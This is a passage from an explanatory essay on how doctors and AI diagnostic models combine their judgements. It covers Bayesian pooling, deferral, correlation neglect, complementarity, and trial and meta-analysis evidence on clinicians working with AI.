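An example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on how the two judgements are combined. A disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among a million people, the doctor flags 700 of the 1,000 who are sick and 9,990 who are healthy, so a person she flags has about a 6.5% chance of being sick. The chance is the same for a person the model flags.

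Averaging the two probabilities is the simplest way to combine them, but it works poorly when the two pieces of evidence support each other. If both flag the same person, the average is still 6.5%, as though the second opinion had added nothing. Averaging suits numerical estimates, such as the width of a tumour, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Bayesian combination instead multiplies the odds of disease by each flag's likelihood ratio, which is 70% divided by 1%, or 70. The odds start at 1 to 999, and if the flags are independent, the two together raise them to 4,900 to 999, a probability of 83.1%. Independent here means that among sick people, and separately among healthy people, the doctor's flag makes the model's no more or less likely. Two weak signals combine into a strong one because independent false alarms rarely fall on the same person. Of the million people,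 490 sick people and about 100 healthy people receive both flags.

When the opinions aren't independent, an analyst needs past cases that record the expert's opinion, the model's output and the true diagnosis. She can then estimate how often the disease occurs with each combination of opinion and output. Mark Steyvers and colleagues have proposed a statistical model of this kind, which combines the confidence of people and machines. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, caution that such methods often rest on strong assumptions, such as normally distributed errors.

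Deferral chooses between the model and the expert instead of merging their opinions. An algorithm looks at each case and decides whose answer to use. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel developed the idea in 2018. Two years later, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag treated "pass this to the expert" as one more answer that a model can learn to give. If only accuracy matters, the ideal rule is to pass a case to the expert whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right about cases like it.

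Suppose a model is right about 95% of ordinary images and 70% of unusual ones, while the expert is right about 85% of both. If half the images are unusual, the model alone is right 82.5% of the time and the expert alone 85%. Using the model for the ordinary images and the expert for the unusual ones raises overall accuracy to 90%, even though neither has become more accurate on either type.

With deferral, the expert doesn't have to work out how much weight a score deserves or spend time on cases that the model handles. But because only one opinion counts in each case, deferral could never get above 6.5% in the two-flag example. The algorithm also needs examples of the expert's own decisions to learn from, and Amin and colleagues point out that the theory treats those decisions as fixed. A radiologist who knows that she receives only the difficult cases may start to read them differently.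 Finding a deferral rule that achieves complementarity is also computationally infeasible in general, according to a result by De Toni and colleagues that Campagner and colleagues cite.

### When both opinions rest on the same evidence

The figure of 83.1% depends heavily on independence. Amin and colleagues don't work out a dependent version of their example, so this one uses invented figures. Suppose the doctor and the model each still flag 70% of sick people and 1% of healthy ones, but agree more often, so that both flag 60% of the sick and 0.5% of the healthy. Out of a million people, 600 sick and 4,995 healthy ones now receive two flags, so the probability of disease after two flags is only about 11%.

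Shared false alarms account for most of the drop in the probability of disease. Two flags are slightly more common among the sick than they would be if the two opinions were independent (60% against 49%), but 50 times as common among the healthy. This would happen if some harmless feature, such as a cyst with a ragged edge, triggered both flags. If the two opinions were exact copies, the second flag would add no information, and the probability of disease would be 6.5%, the same as after one flag.

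Amin and colleagues measure this dependence with an overlap coefficient. They picture the world as a large collection of small, equally informative clues about the patient. The expert has some of them and so does the model:

overlap = clues that both have / all the clues that the model has

The overlap runs from 0, where all of the model's information is new to the expert, to 1, where she already has all of it. At 1, even a very accurate model adds nothing to her judgement, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a model will help an expert.

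They also argue that overlap depends mainly on the subject and changes little as models improve. If a better model picks up more clues at random from the same hospital records, the expert will already know roughly the same proportion of them. Overlap would change if the model gained a new source, such as a different kind of scan, or if the expert began to look at other evidence.

The coefficient is hard to measure because nobody can list the clues a radiologist uses. In mammography, she and the software look at the same image, which suggests a high overlap, but the network may respond to textures that she can't see. Shared errors are easier to count. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that each hospital count them before adopting a language model for diagnosis. Unaided doctors and the model would diagnose the same set of cases, and reviewers would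 compare both with a reference answer.

In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The doctor's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. A hospital that assumed the errors were independent would expect both to be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), which is about 7 cases instead of the actual 15.

The audit needs very many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if double failures exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent, and restricting it or collecting more cases if the uncertainty range includes that limit. With the error rates in their example, even an independent pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could check that many diagnoses against a reliable answer.

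The two judgements can also stop being independent once the doctor and the model interact. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it came first and 48% when it came after the doctor's. Agreement from a model that has already been given the doctor's answer is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

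### How a useful model can do harm

An expert who counts shared evidence twice can do worse with a model than without one. If a treatment in the dependent example harms a healthy person as much as it helps a sick one, a doctor should give it only when disease is more likely than not. On her own she treats nobody, because a person she flags has only a 6.5% chance of disease. With the model, she combines the two flags as if they were independent, believes that a person flagged by both has an 83% chance, and treats 5,595 people, of whom 4,995 are healthy. The actual chance is 11%, so the model still gave her useful information, because 11% might justify a cheap further test where 6.5% would not.

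This mistake is correlation neglect, and Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues have measured it in an experiment with radiologists. Amin and colleagues fit it into a general equation for the benefit of giving an expert a model:

benefit = value of the model's new information − loss from misusing it

The first term is what a perfect reasoner would gain from adding the model's output to what the expert already knows. The second term is how much worse the expert's actual decisions are than that reasoner's. The equation holds exactly for several common measures of error, including squared error. If the second term is larger, the model does harm, even though its information is good.

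They then consider an expert who knows how reliable she and the model each are but treats their judgements as independent. If the overlap is below one half, the model always helps her, because most of its information is new. Above one half, a weak model makes her judgement worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves it.

The table below applies their formulas to an overlap of 67%. The figures are average squared errors, on a scale where someone with no information about the patient would score 1. Precision measures how much information each party has, and the expert's is set at 1.

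| Model's precision | Expert alone | Model alone | Expert who double-counts | Perfect combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

With the weak model, the expert who double-counts does slightly worse than she would alone. With a model as good as she is, she does better than either would alone. With the strongest model, she does better than she would alone but worse than the model would alone. In this example, when the overlap is above 75%, having her use the model is never the best arrangement, and the best choice switches directly from the expert alone to the model alone as the model improves.

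Amin and colleagues conclude that if models keep improving and people keep using them in the same way, the model alone will eventually do better than the expert and model together. An expert who reasoned perfectly would always add something, however little, so in their framework the model alone does better only because of the expert's mistakes. Training experts to recognise evidence they share with the model would delay this outcome, as would displays that separate what is new in a model's advice from what the expert already knows, or models trained specifically to predict what experts miss.

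Rearranging the same formulas shows, however, that the model alone beats the expert who double-counts only when it has more than half of her information. In the table's example, the threshold is about 74%. If most of what a doctor knows comes from examining and talking to the patient, and none of that reaches the model, the model stays below the threshold however well it uses the records. Automation is therefore more plausible for reading scans, where the software receives the whole image, than for bedside diagnosis. In the last row of the table, perfect combination beats the model alone by only 0.002, which would hardly justify the expert's time.

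### Why no simple rule is safe

Even when the expert and the model both give calibrated probabilities, combining them by a fixed rule, such as averaging them or following whichever is more confident, can be less accurate than relying on either alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked which fixed rules for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no are never less accurate than the least accurate party. Only rules that essentially always follow the same party meet even this low standard.

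An invented example with 100 patients shows how averaging can fail:

| Expert's probability | Model's probability | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 40% | 15 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 15 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an expert and a model assess the same 100 patients, and both are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 75 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, and 60 of them have it. Each gives the other 25 a 40% chance, and 10 of them have it. If each answers yes above 50%, each is right about 75 patients. They disagree about 30 patients, all of whom are healthy. The average for these patients is 60%, so averaging gives a yes for all 30. It also gives a no for the 10 patients whom both put at 40%, all of whom have the disease, so it is right about only 60 patients. Following the more confident party gives the same result, because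 80% is further from 50% than 40% is.

The expert's 80% is accurate across all the patients she gives it to, but not among those on whom the model disagrees with her. Calibration doesn't reveal this, but a record of what happened to past patients with each pair of answers would. In this example, someone with that record could diagnose all 100 patients correctly.

The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't imply that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues describe two ways around the theorem. One is to use independent opinions, but nobody can guarantee independence when a person and a model study the same patient. The other is to learn from records of both opinions and the outcome for each case, as deferral algorithms do.

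The theorem itself also has one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because nothing the other party knows could change the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest using this exception to design an arrangement in which one party normally decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes, which is close to Meehl's view of the broken leg. But the exception requires certainty, and even an expert whose 95% confidence is well calibrated may be wrong to override.

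### When a team beats both of its members

Campagner and colleagues don't assume any particular rule for combining opinions, and simply count what happens to them. In their setting the expert gives an answer, sees the model's, and then makes a final decision. If she never abandons an answer on which both agreed, then

team's accuracy − model's accuracy = model errors she corrected − correct outputs she overruled

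with both terms as shares of all cases. A matching equation compares the team with the expert alone. Complementarity therefore requires two things. When the final decision sides with the expert against the model, she must be right more often than not, and when it sides with the model, the model must be right more often than not. If the model is the more accurate of the two, only the first needs checking, because a team that beats the better party also beats the worse one.

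These conditions nearly restate what it means to beat both parties, so they can't predict which teams will succeed, but they can help identify where a team goes wrong. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven sets of medical decisions and found complementarity in three. In a study of knee scans, the radiologists were right 76% of the time before seeing the model's answer and 77% afterwards, while the model alone was right 80% of the time. The radiologists overruled the model 440 times and were right in only 202 of those cases.

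In all four studies without complementarity, the model was more accurate than the doctors. The doctors fell short mainly because they were too reluctant to change their minds. When they were wrong and the model was right, they stuck to their own answer in 59% to 84% of cases. Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it, but this fits their counts less well, because doctors who were right kept their answer against a wrong model at least 84% of the time. In the two studies with the largest gains, on spinal X-rays and bowel lesions, doctors stuck to a wrong answer against a correct model in only about a fifth of cases. Those were also the only two studies that used real software instead of simulated advice, which may have made the advice easier to judge.

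An expert usually knows less about a new model than these equations require. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when she can be sure of benefiting if she doesn't know how closely the model's outputs follow the truth. Such a guarantee is always possible if the model is at least slightly informative and its errors are uncorrelated with hers, or run in the opposite direction. If the two sets of errors tend to go the same way, it is possible only when

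γ < δ × (share of the variation in her estimates that is error)

Here γ is the largest covariance between her errors and the model's that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the model's outputs and the truth. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. The last factor shrinks as the expert becomes more accurate, so a very good expert can safely use an unfamiliar model only if the two share almost no errors.

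Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which newer models have since overtaken. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on questions about world events and economic data, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Part of the 0.96 may be unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34 respectively. Human and model errors then tended to run in opposite directions only on the social science experiments, where combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6%.

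Complementarity may also be the wrong goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that people can establish it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the model today. It is also purely relative, so a poor doctor with a poor model can achieve it and still be wrong about most patients. And it doesn't measure the size of the gain or the time and effort needed to achieve it.

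In the Swedish screening trial described earlier, for example, the time saved for radiologists would have made the new procedure worthwhile even if it had found no additional cancers. Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one sign among several that a way of working is reliable. That seems right, because patients benefit from accurate decisions whether or not the team is more accurate than either member alone.

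### Pooling diagnoses by rule

A computer can also combine the opinions, so that nobody has to judge how much weight to give the model. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform for doctors. Each description gave a patient's symptoms, history and test results. The team had 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors and asked each of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for its five most likely diagnoses in each case.

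The program first matched different names for the same disease, using a standard medical vocabulary. It then gave each diagnosis a score of 1 if it was first on a list, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. If a doctor lists pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia, and a model lists heart failure and then pulmonary embolism, the totals are 1.5 for pulmonary embolism, 1 for heart failure and 0.5 for pneumonia. The program also multiplied each score by a weight for its source. It learned these weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all the doctors shared one, because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

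Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, and all five pooled together outperformed 85% of doctors, but adding one doctor's list of diagnoses still improved the results of every model. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual doctor had included it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five doctors had included it in 55% to 65%. A doctor and a model were also less likely to choose the same wrong diagnosis than two models were.

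This is good evidence that doctors and models can hold different information, and that a simple formula can use it. The procedure also avoids two of the problems above: doctors and models answered separately, so neither could copy the other, and nobody had to estimate how much they overlapped. However, the program used only each source's overall accuracy, with no information about when to trust that source.

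The result may not apply to mammograms. The medical vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while right answers match. When the question is whether a woman has cancer, there is only one wrong answer, so any two parties who are both wrong must agree. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the study, likewise says that the advantage applies particularly to open-ended questions and less to yes-or-no decisions.

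Zöller and colleagues add that editors choose the platform's cases partly for their teaching value, so the improvement is probably an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The models are also several generations old. Adding doctors helped the weakest model most and the best one least, so the gain from a single doctor may be considerably smaller with current models. Only a new comparison could show whether there is still any gain.

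Pooling several doctors' opinions on every patient would also be expensive. Zöller and colleagues mention a cheaper version, in which a second doctor gives an opinion only if the first disagrees with the models or is unsure. Amoei and colleagues also recommend sending disagreements to an independent second doctor. This directs expert time to the cases where doctor and model disagree, but no second doctor checks the cases where both make the same mistake.

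## Do experts do better with a model than without one?

Usually the doctor sees the model's output and makes up her own mind. Few clinics have a program that pools opinions by formula. Researchers judge the results by two standards, which people often confuse. One compares experts who have the model with experts who don't. The other, the test for complementarity, compares experts who have the model with the expert alone or the model alone, whichever does better.

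Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of her patients, a model is right about 90%, and the doctor using the model is right about 80%. The model has made her much more accurate, but it would have been right more often without her. Where the law requires a doctor to decide, it is useful to compare doctors who use the model with doctors who don't. When a hospital is free to choose who decides, the relevant comparison is with whichever is more accurate alone, the doctor or the model.

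### An experiment with chest X-rays

The experiment on correlation neglect mentioned earlier allows both comparisons. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and the rest worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The AI was CheXpert, a network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays.

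The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The team independently varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). CheXpert never had the history, and it gave a probability for each condition. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

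Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so the team had each of them work under several conditions. One group of 159 each read 60 cases, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice. Another 33 each read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the earlier predictions. The remaining 35 each read 50 cases, first without the AI and then with it.

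Five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience decided what counted as correct by reading every case along with the patient's history. A condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

By that standard, CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own reports reached 0.88, so the reports added useful information. Showing the radiologists the predictions did not make their assessments more accurate on average, but showing them the clinical history brought their probabilities about 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

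The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. When they could see them, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, and the reading took slightly longer.

The average effect is small because gains and losses nearly cancel. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted that a condition was very unlikely, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had already been confident that nothing was there. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

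### What the radiologists did with the predictions

Extra information can't make a perfect reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been making mistakes. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what a perfect reasoner would have concluded. They used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both with and without the AI. A learning program took the radiologists' unaided reports and the AI's predictions and estimated how likely the condition was, given both. The team then fitted an equation to what the radiologists actually reported when they saw the AI:

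log(odds with the AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + *d* × log(odds without the AI)

A perfect reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to her own opinion, which is automation neglect. If *b* is larger, she shows automation bias. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. At that value of *b*, the flag in the invented screening programme, which has a likelihood ratio of 16, would move a radiologist only as far as a ratio of about 2 should.

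Automation neglect can't explain why some predictions did harm. A radiologist who moves her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, is no worse off than if she hadn't moved it. The harm must come from moving it too far or in the wrong direction. An invented case shows how the latter can happen.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI predicts 30%. Taken alone, the AI's prediction is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the base rate. But the AI has processed the same shadow. If it usually gives much higher predictions when a patient with such a shadow has the condition, 30% is a reason for her to lower her estimate. If she instead treats the prediction as independent evidence, she raises her estimate, from 60% to about 67% with the weights above.

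Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, a general form of correlation neglect. Seeing a prediction between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' reported probabilities on average, whereas a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. An equation in which radiologists ignored the overlap also fitted their reports much better than two versions in which they allowed for it.

The team also sorted the unaided readings by how the theory predicted the AI would affect a radiologist who ignored the overlap. In about a quarter of them, she should still have gained from the AI, and seeing its prediction moved her probability 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict. In slightly less than a quarter, she should have moved the wrong way, and her probability ended up 4.2 points further from the verdict. In the remaining half or so, she should have moved the right way but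 possibly too far, so the theory made no firm prediction. Her probability in these readings ended up 3.2 points further from the verdict.

The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This is evidence against another possible explanation of the results, fear of lawsuits, since a radiologist who worries about missing something might raise her estimate when the AI suggests a problem but never lower it.

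The evidence for the two mistakes is weaker than the evidence that uncertain predictions did harm, which the experiment showed directly. Identifying the mistakes depends on assuming that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture all the relevant information that she and the AI both got from the image. It also depends on a comparison of equations that the team had not planned in advance.

### Why the best design keeps the AI from the radiologist

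Agarwal and colleagues next worked out who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists actually behave. Their rule, a form of deferral, uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or to a radiologist who does. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and, based on the participants' recommendations, treated a false positive as half as bad as a miss.

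For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best rule for assigning cases gives almost all of them to the AI if a miss costs less than $100. As misses become more expensive, the rule gives radiologists more cases, up to about half, most of them without the AI's prediction. When the AI predicts with high confidence that nothing is there, seeing the prediction makes radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone is more accurate still and takes none of their time. When the prediction is uncertain, radiologists do better without seeing it. So a radiologist using the AI is rarely the best choice. The most accurate version of the rule makes fewer costly mistakes than having a radiologist read every case unaided, and it saves about $4.90 per patient.

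If radiologists reasoned perfectly, it would be best to show them the AI's prediction in most cases, provided misses were considered harmful enough. The advice to keep radiologists and the AI apart therefore depends on the radiologists' mistakes, and it would no longer hold if training corrected them. The participants had only written instructions, a video and fifty example cases, which is much less practice than a radiologist would get in a year of using the software. Agarwal and colleagues also note that radiologists might behave differently once they knew how the rule chose their cases.

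CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer algorithm would probably be confident more often and right more often. Under the theory of overlap described earlier, a radiologist who double-counts shared evidence can still benefit from a strong enough model. Current software might therefore help radiologists do better than they would unaided, which CheXpert did not, even as they fell further behind the software alone.

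The standard of correctness is a more serious limitation, because it consists of opinions. A radiologist or a program that detects a real abnormality counts as wrong if most of the five specialists overlooked it. The team tried several other ways of setting the standard and found the same pattern, but all of them relied on radiologists' judgements. For many chest conditions nothing better exists. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, surgery or autopsy. The clinical history may also look a little more useful than it is, since the specialists who set the standard had read the same notes.

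### The pattern across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people hired online, and the tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds.

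The team converted the experiments' 370 effect sizes to one scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unaided people. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

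Most of those experiments used simple classifiers, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the results may not hold for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers, with results up to October 26, 2026.

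| Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes in the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence. The newer one has its own weaknesses. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and fewer than a tenth of its 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most researchers who study people working with generative AI evidently don't measure how well the AI does alone, so they can't tell whether the people are adding anything.

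In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. One research team found both patterns using the same procedure on several tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Campagner and colleagues' seven sets of medical decisions, described earlier, also fit the pattern, since the model did better alone in all four sets that showed no complementarity.

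Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Automation neglect would explain the pattern more simply, since people who rely too heavily on their own opinion lose little when it is better than the AI's and a lot when it is worse. Both explanations may be right, and the data can't distinguish between them.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of answers, as in most diagnosis, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19, though with only 34 effect sizes this could be chance. In the newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the job. Dividing the work this way is worth testing in medicine, but the studies that did so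 may have differed in other ways too.

The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital. But it is a reason not to assume that a doctor with a good model will beat the model alone.

### Doctors with chatbots

Language models became good enough for diagnosis only after most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had been done. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported the early trial that attracted the most attention in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT in addition to their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning. For the reasoning, they assessed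 whether the possible diagnoses were plausible, the evidence the doctor gave for and against each, and what the doctor would do next.

The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had carefully developed, scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. Perhaps the doctors wrote poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but nobody tested these explanations.

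A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors five cases in which they had to decide what to do for a patient, which is often a matter of judgement. Here GPT-4 did help. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors who used it scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time may account for some of the improvement.

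A newer trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a better procedure would help with diagnosis, using the same six cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a colleague. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Seventy doctors took part between December 2024 and January 2025. Some saw the model's opinion before forming their own, and the others gave their own first.

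Doctors did clearly better with the model than without it. They averaged 85% when they saw its opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% without it. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

The gain over unaided doctors is less certain than it looks, because the trial had no separate group without the model. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the model's opinion second and could then revise. Reviewing a case twice may improve anyone's answers a little, even without a model. Everett and colleagues credit their procedure for the difference from the earlier trial, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both, but their participants also had more experience with chatbots.

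The order of opinions made no significant difference to the overall score, but doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the model came second, it tended to repeat the doctor's ideas, which is the loss of independence described earlier. Doctors who gave their opinion first still improved their diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases after reading the model's opinion, and did worse in 8%.

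### A trial in Kenyan clinics

All of these doctors worked on written cases, without patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial with patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and no medical degree, provide most of the care there. The trial randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a language model, and 9,691 patients took part between April and July 2025. The model, which Michigan Public (2026) identifies as GPT-4o, checked the officers' notes in the background and raised an alert when something looked wrong.

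The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore neither showed a benefit nor ruled out a worthwhile one. The estimate was imprecise, even with 9,691 patients, because treatment rarely failed in either group.

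Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits saw a clearer difference in the records. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the model, and the treatment plans and notes were better too. Yet officers with the model were no better at prescribing antibiotics or at recognising high blood pressure or malnutrition. The notes may have been better partly because the alerts prompted officers to write more down.

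*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same company's clinics, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, after the company encouraged officers to use it. Michigan Public describes an officer who says the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. Individual cases like this are compatible with the trial's result, because most primary care patients recover whether or not the first diagnosis was right.

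The trial had no group in which the model decided alone, but reviewers examined 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92%. The officers followed the advice completely in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The reviewers thought the officers' decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 72%. If the reviewers were right, the officers missed much of the benefit the model could have provided, as the radiologists had with CheXpert.

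### How good models are alone

The strongest recent result for a model working alone comes from Microsoft. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests to reach a diagnosis. It receives only the information it asks for. One language model plays five doctors, each with a different job: proposing diagnoses, choosing tests, arguing against the favoured diagnosis, watching the cost and checking the work.

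Microsoft's researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the work appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to figures Microsoft announced then, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), MAI-DxO was correct about 83% of the time and doctors who could look things up about 36%. In one case, a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. An ordinary GPT-5 focused on nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO took into account the patient's past stomach surgery and the fact that they rarely ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

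An earlier version of the comparison, in 2025, was less fair to the doctors. Margondai and colleagues point out that the doctors, who averaged 20%, could not use search engines or consult colleagues. Letting doctors look things up narrowed the gap, but it remained large. The doctors were still generalists (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), whereas a hospital would normally send such patients to specialists. Every case was also a diagnostic puzzle. A test on ordinary patients might show how often the system suspects a rare disease in someone with a common one.

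On cases like these, comparing assisted doctors with unaided ones is now almost uninformative, since a doctor could more than double her accuracy by simply copying the system's answers. It is much harder to beat the system, which was wrong in about 52 of the 304 cases. A doctor using it would have to correct more of those errors than she introduced by overruling it in the other 252. She could still be useful if she knew when to overrule it, and the pooled diagnoses described earlier suggest that doctors sometimes name a disease that models miss. But that result and the trials with doctors above all involved older models, so assisted doctors could now trail the best current model by more than they did in those trials.

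The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla reviewed hundreds of studies for a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in September 2026. They concluded that AI alone will probably soon do better at the thinking part of medicine than doctors alone or doctors with AI (summarised in IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对*, 2026). They expect the gap to grow as models improve and doctors who depend on them lose skills. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies were simulations and that others contradicted the conclusion. He also cited research in which most patients failed to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot.

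Whyte's last point shows a weakness in most tests of models alone. In the written cases, a clinician had already examined the patient and decided which facts to record. Getting the facts from a worried patient is harder, so a model's accuracy on prepared cases may not predict how well it would do. Microsoft plans to let real patients use its system at an American medical centre, which should provide better evidence.

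Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's work. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors remain better at weighing treatment options. Emanuel and Khosla's prediction is plausible for naming a disease from a good set of facts, but much less so for the work that comes before and after.

### Why breast screening looks different

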